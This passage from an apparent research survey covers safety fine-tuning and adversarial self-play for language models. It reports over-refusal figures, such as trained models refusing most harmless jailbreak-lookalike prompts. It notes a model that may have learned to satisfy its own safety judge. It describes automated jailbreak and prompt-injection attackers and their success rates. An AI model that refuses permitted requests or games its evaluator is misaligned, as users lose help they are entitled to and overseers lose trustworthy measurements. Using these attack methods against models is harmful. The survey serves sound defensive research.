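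Other methods select prompts by how often the model fails on them. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on the prompts that most often led to harmful answers, paired with safe answers from the same model. The rate of harmful answers to a set of jailbreak prompts fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to 1–3%. However, the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%.

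Mixing in an equal number of such harmless prompts brought refusals down to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, still well above their original level, while harmful answers rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. With this mixture, training on the hardest half of the prompts led to 35–50% fewer harmful answers than training on a random half.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar trade-off when replaying 500 safety examples during later training. Reducing the share of harmful requests in these examples from 70% to 50% lowered wrongful refusals by 11 to 15 points and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. The paper tested this change on only one model, with two orders of training tasks.

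Selecting prompts by failure rate works for common failures but can miss rare ones. A prompt that gets a safe answer 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe after a few dozen samples. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) describes a method for problem solving that focuses on problems a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it would give this prompt low priority. The method periodically retests solved problems, but a short retest would almost always miss the failure too.

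Replaying old failures can also destabilize training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy samples a bad output less often as its probability falls, so training pushes that probability down less. If the output is replayed, training keeps lowering its log-probability without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that a KL penalty can reduce this instability but slows learning, and proposes an update that treats good and bad examples differently. RePULSe reduces the problem by generating new failures and weighting them by the policy's current probabilities.

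### Lowering the likelihood of single tokens

Unlikelihood training (2019) adds the loss −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. RePULSe lowers log p instead. The two methods produce very different gradients on a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

| Token's probability | Pressure from lowering log p | Pressure from unlikelihood |
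|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

RePULSe does not use unlikelihood training because it hardly affects tokens that are already rare. It also penalizes near-certain tokens most strongly, and even in a harmful answer many of these are commas, spaces and ordinary grammar. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that this can damage basic language ability and make gradients explode. The loss does grow without limit as a token's probability approaches 1, but the size of its gradient with respect to that token's logit never exceeds 1, so repeatedly penalizing ordinary tokens seems a more serious danger than exploding gradients.

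Minimizing log p has little effect on high-probability tokens, but it keeps pushing down the probability of tokens that are already rare. RePULSe uses a KL penalty and a small ω to limit the damage. The best values of ω were usually 0.1 to 0.2, and larger values reduced the average return too much.

### Where the lost probability goes

When training lowers the probability of one output, the probability of others must rise. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when several tokens share most of the probability, penalizing one of them mostly raises the probability of the other leading tokens. *e3* (2025) shows that penalizing a single wrong choice that has high probability moves probability to choices the model has rarely tried. These results are compatible because the most likely remaining tokens gain the most in both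 cases. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that penalizing wrong answers to math problems moved probability to other plausible candidates.

This is mostly reassuring for rare harm, since suppressing an output with probability 1 in 10,000 frees little probability for other outputs. But an output can be rare even when most of its tokens are likely in context. Suppose a model agrees to explain how to make a poison once in 10,000 samples, and after agreeing it names one substance 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Penalizing the name of the first substance makes the second more likely, while penalizing the agreement makes both less likely. RePULSe lowers the log-probability of the whole answer, so it penalizes both the agreement and the name.

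Harmless answers can also lose probability if they share wording with harmful ones. In RePULSe's smaller experiment, harmful samples from the proposal and evasive answers from the trained policy both often opened with "What a great question". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) observed a related effect in reasoning tasks, where training on wrong answers held back the probability of correct ones. It recommends reducing the influence of selected tokens in the wrong answers instead of ignoring those answers.

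### Dependence on the scorer

The proposal searches for outputs with low rewards, which include good outputs that the reward model scores too low. In the main experiments, the same reward model guided the proposal, trained the policy and determined which test outputs counted as bad. The researchers read some outputs to set thresholds that would exclude most nonsense, but no independent judge or human raters measured the final harm rates. Training and testing would both miss harmful outputs with high rewards.

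Reusing the proposal to evaluate the trained policy would create another blind spot, because training has already suppressed the failures that this proposal finds.

A capable proposal would itself be dangerous, since its purpose is to produce the worst outputs the policy might give. The paper acknowledges that someone could steal, leak or misuse such a model, although its own models were too small for this to matter much. A developer would have to secure the proposal at least as carefully as the policy, or delete it after training.

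## Adversarial prompts during training

Changing the wording of a prompt can turn a rare harmful output into a common one. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 answered one reworded request harmfully an estimated 19% of the time, so a batch of 512 answers would contain about 97 harmful ones. A batch of answers to the original request would almost never contain any. Some training methods therefore add an attacker, usually a second language model, that searches for such prompts while the main model learns to resist them. A learned proposal instead keeps the prompt the same and changes which outputs are used in training.

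### The two-player objective

Let h(x) be the average harm score of the policy's answers to prompt x, and let the attacker be a distribution ρ over prompts. The policy minimizes harm on the prompts that the attacker chooses to maximize it:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[h_\pi(x)\big].$$

If the attacker can choose any prompt, the inner maximum is the harm on the single worst one. CVaR over a fixed set of n prompts also has an inner maximum, but over weights:

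$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,h_\pi(x_i),\qquad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

With 1,000 prompts and α = 0.01, CVaR gives the ten most harmful prompts a weight of 0.1 each. A wording outside the set has no weight at any α. Suppose a model answers each of the 1,000 prompts harmfully 1% of the time, but answers a rewording of one of them harmfully 40% of the time. The average and the CVaR over the set are both 0.01, while the worst case over all wordings is at least 0.4.

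In practice the attacker has limits too. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, add a KL penalty that keeps the attacker close to its own reference model, so that it writes readable text. If the attacker's reward were h itself and the penalty had weight β, the inner maximum would become

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{h_\pi(x)/\beta}\big],$$

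which is the exponential average that RePULSe applies to outputs. With β = 0.1, the best attacker makes a prompt that always causes harm about 22,000 times as likely, relative to a prompt that never does, as its reference model would. A wording that the reference model would write once in 100,000 tries could then make up 18% of the attacks. One that it would write once in a billion tries would still hardly ever appear.

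The objective takes the worst case over prompts but averages over the answers to each prompt, so a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer gives the attacker almost no reward.

### What an approximate attacker misses

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an attacker and a model reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, the model gives a safe response to every prompt. If some prompt led to an unsafe response, the attacker would gain by always sending it, and the model would then do better by refusing everything.

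The proof assumes that the model gives a single response to each prompt. If the model samples its answers, the equilibrium limits only their average score. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal 0 and a good answer 1, and the attacker always sends a prompt for which a refusal is the best response. On some other prompt, the model could answer unsafely 40% of the time and well 60% of the time. The average score on that prompt is 0.2, which is above 0, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it, and good answers have again offset harmful ones.

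*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by requiring the best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. However, no training run covers every prompt, and the KL penalty in the loss leaves some probability on every answer the reference policy can give.

A real attacker finds only some of the bad prompts, so its success rate is a lower bound on the worst case. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in each round of training, the current attacker succeeded against the current model only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time. But X-Teaming, an automated attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation, got harmful answers to 79.1% of requests from a model trained with the same method. It had ten strategies for each request, and 37.5% of the individual strategies worked.

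### One round of training

Researchers have trained attackers with reinforcement learning since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues trained one against a fixed model. *HarmBench* (2024) added strong automated attacks to safety training and reported what was then the best resistance to GCG, an automated search for text that gets a request past a model's safeguards. In the newer methods, the attacker and the model learn at the same time.

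A round starts with a harmful or harmless seed prompt. The attacker rewrites it, the model answers, and a classifier or language model judges the result. Wen and colleagues then reward the model for a safe answer and for correctly deciding whether to refuse. If each part is worth one point, the rewards are as follows.

| Seed prompt | Model's answer | Reward for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
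| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite of the model's reward, so it also gains when the model refuses a harmless request. This means the model can't win by refusing everything. But the scheme rewards a safe, informative reply to a harmful request less than a flat refusal.

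Paulus and colleagues reward such replies instead. They also argue against giving the attacker and the model exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the model write gibberish. Their attacker must make the model treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. A judge checks that each rewrite keeps the seed's meaning. This check matters because only about 60% of rewrites stayed faithful in an experiment by Liu and colleagues where the attacker trained against a fixed model.

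Liu and colleagues use one set of weights for both the attacker and the defender, which saves memory. Wen and colleagues object that the two roles pull the weights in opposite directions, and Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write attacks on request is unsafe by definition. Safety-trained models used as separate attackers often refuse to write attacks. Wen and colleagues first fine-tune their attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, whereas *CHASE* (2026) gives its attacker no templates and relies on reward alone.

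### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B before and after training. PAIR is an attack in which a language model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's answers. None of these methods used it in training. The lookalikes are harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, taken from the public dataset WildJailbreak.

| Method | Harmful answers, own attacker | Harmful answers, PAIR | Lookalikes answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
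|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | near 0% by the end | 30.5% → 18.5% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 55.6% → 11.3% | 45.0% → 7.2% | 100% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| Wen and colleagues | 25.8% → 3.8% | 44.4% → 25.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | 86.7% → 5.3% | 44.4% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 99.4% | 94.0% → 94.0% |

The setups differ, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. For example, Paulus and colleagues count an attack by their own attacker as successful if any of ten attempts succeeds. All four methods also reduce PAIR's success rate, though mostly by a smaller proportion than their own attacker's. The increase in refusals is small, but it can be much larger on another model. After the same training by Paulus and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.9% of the lookalikes, down from 98.8%.

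Transfer is weaker for attacks that look less like the training prompts. The Qwen model from Paulus and colleagues still gave harmful answers 25.3% of the time against GCG, which often produces unreadable text. Under X-Teaming, Wen and colleagues' method lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 94.9% to 85.4%, and Yu and colleagues' method lowered it to 79.1%.

The academic runs used little compute. Liu and colleagues used four H200 GPUs for two to four hours, or at most 16 GPU-hours. Paulus and colleagues used 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or at most 768 GPU-hours.

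*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a far larger effort at OpenAI. Training the attacker took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It mainly learned prompt injection, in which text in a web page, email or file is meant to take control of a model that reads it. The researchers then added its attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, but held out the most successful half for testing, along with several datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the group where it did best.

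In scenarios from a 2025 competition, an attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and they measured resistance to hidden instructions, which is different from refusing harmful requests.

### Whether the attacker is what helps

Liu and colleagues compared training on adversarial prompts with training on fixed prompts, using the same rewards. Training on fixed prompts amounts to expected-reward training with a harm penalty. In the table, "imitation" means extra supervised training on the original model's answers to harmless prompts. The last column is a win rate on general instructions.

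| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak attacks | Harmful answers, HarmBench attacks | Lookalikes answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 27.8% | 99.2% | 33.4% |
| Fixed prompts | 59.4% | 13.2% | 98.5% | 22.9% |
| Self-play | 31.8% | 7.6% | 94.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed prompts and imitation | 56.6% | 15.9% | 99.2% | 35.6% |
| Self-play and imitation | 48.9% | 16.1% | 97.9% | 34.9% |

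Without imitation, self-play leaves a little over half as much harm as training on fixed prompts, but both models lose about a third of their win rate. Imitation restores the win rate but removes most of self-play's advantage, and all of it on the HarmBench attacks. Self-play also has no advantage on these attacks for Llama 3.1 8B, with 14.4% against 13.7% for fixed prompts (lower is better). It does better than fixed prompts for the other three models: 17.8% against 19.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 6.4% against 8.4% for a 14-billion-parameter one, and 22.1% against 26.0% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safeguards removed.

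When Wen and colleagues removed the attacker and trained the model on plain harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% for their full method. But it answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 96.8% for the full method. In this experiment, training with the attacker did not reduce harmful answers, but it made the model less prone to refuse, perhaps because the attacker also supplied disguised harmless prompts to practice on.

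When Paulus and colleagues kept the attacker but stopped it from learning to attack better, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Changing the judge to score each answer separately instead of comparing two did more damage, with rates of 30.8% and 14.1%. Letting the attacker learn seems to help, but a poor training signal can outweigh that benefit.

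### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker has an incentive to repeat itself. If one type of prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the attacker gets the highest average reward by sending only the first type. Once the model resists that type, the attacker switches to another, and the model may lose its resistance to the old one. Yu and colleagues call the repetition "strategy collapse" and the loss of resistance "adversarial forgetting".

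Liu and colleagues classified attacks into 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks against a fixed model, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that attack diversity still tended to collapse when both players trained with GRPO, and that two recent countermeasures did not solve the problem.

Collapse can leave an attacker weaker than it was before training. Yu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *MAGIC*, tested the *MAGIC* attacker on four models it had not trained against. By the end of training, it succeeded 14.3% of the time on average, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker, so resisting its attacks is weak evidence that a model is robust.

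Their remedy divides attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. The attacker earns a bonus for adding to rarely used cells, which is halved if the attack fails. Its late attacks covered 88% of the cells, against 46% for *MAGIC*. The reported entropies suggest a smaller difference, since they match attacks spread evenly over about 32 cells for the new attacker and 29 for *MAGIC*. Still, the new attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time against the same four models.

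To prevent forgetting, Yu and colleagues also keep a pool of successful attacks and retest them on the current model. They prioritize attacks that still work and those with little recent evidence. They drop an attack once they have enough evidence to estimate its success rate and the estimate is below 45%. An attack that works a third of the time would therefore probably be dropped, so the pool protects against the return of common failures but does little about rare ones.

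Wallace and colleagues use many target models instead. With a single target, their attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With nine, it looked for weaknesses specific to each, and attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically gives the target more safety training, which lowers the reward for old attacks. It reports a 400-fold gain in success rate when testing one method's attacks on models defended against another's. The baseline rate must have been at most 0.25%, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

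*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several other rewards for novelty and recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate, because a collapse in diversity would not show up in the success rate alone.

### Perturbing activations

An attack does not have to be a prompt. Text consists of separate tokens, so gradient descent cannot adjust it directly, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) explains. It can adjust the numbers inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a part f that turns a prompt into internal activations and a part g that turns activations into an answer. With a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ for each prompt, a typical version of the objective is

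$$\min_{f,g}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big),$$

where the loss 𝓛 is low when the answer is probable. The perturbation δ makes the harmful answer as likely as it can within the size limit ε, and training then makes the harmless answer likely despite it. No attacker model is necessary, and one perturbation can stand in for many prompts. But some perturbations may match no possible prompt, and resisting those could cost helpfulness for nothing.

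Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to compare their method with a model trained this way and with circuit breakers, which make the model's internal states unusable when those states lead toward harm.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers, HarmBench attacks | Harmful answers, plain HarmBench requests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.9% | 16.3% | 92.4% | 24.7% |
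| Self-play and imitation | 13.8% | 4.7% | 94.8% | 22.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 10.5% | 12.8% | 93.6% | 25.7% |

Latent adversarial training nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model also refused almost every harmless XSTest prompt. It still answered 82% of the harmless lookalike prompts in WildJailbreak, so the problem may be specific to XSTest-style prompts. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of XSTest prompts answered fell to 55%. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method offers the better compromise, but on Llama, circuit breakers did better against the HarmBench attacks with no loss on AlpacaEval 2.

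Over-refusal may depend on how perturbations are chosen. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without jailbreak prompts. It reports consistent resistance to six families of attack and fewer refusals of borderline prompts than with latent adversarial training or circuit breakers.

### Harm on plain requests

Adversarial training also reduces harmful answers to undisguised requests, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the judge. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both as the training reward and as the judge in their main tests, and they used GPT-4o as the judge in others. Both sets included undisguised HarmBench requests.

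| Harmful answers before → after training | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0% → 0.9% | 25.6% → 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.4% → 0.4% | 17.8% → 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% → 0.9% | 26.7% → 5.6% |

For Qwen2.5 7B, the judges agreed before training and differed by a factor of 13 afterward. The two test setups may differ in other ways, but one would expect this gap if the model had partly learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard. When Yu and colleagues rescored their models with two other judges, their method still beat *MAGIC*. This supports the ranking more than the size of the improvement.

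*TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the evaluator as a third player, on the grounds that a fixed evaluator cannot stay reliable for long. A learning evaluator still needs a source of correct labels, or it could drift along with the other two players.

The attacker does not seem necessary for this drop either. On plain HarmBench requests, Liu and colleagues measured 4.4% harmful answers for Qwen2.5 7B after self-play with imitation and 4.0% after training on fixed prompts with imitation. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 1.0% and 1.1%. Both kinds of training also included undisguised requests.

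These rates come from tests at temperature 0, where the model gives its most likely answer, so they miss harmful answers that appear only in some samples. Angell and colleagues found that such answers can affect far more requests than a temperature 0 test suggests. Adversarial training might make them rarer by teaching the model to avoid the harm itself, or it might leave them as common as before by teaching the model only to recognize suspicious wording. Sampling many answers to plainly worded requests, before and after training, would distinguish the two.
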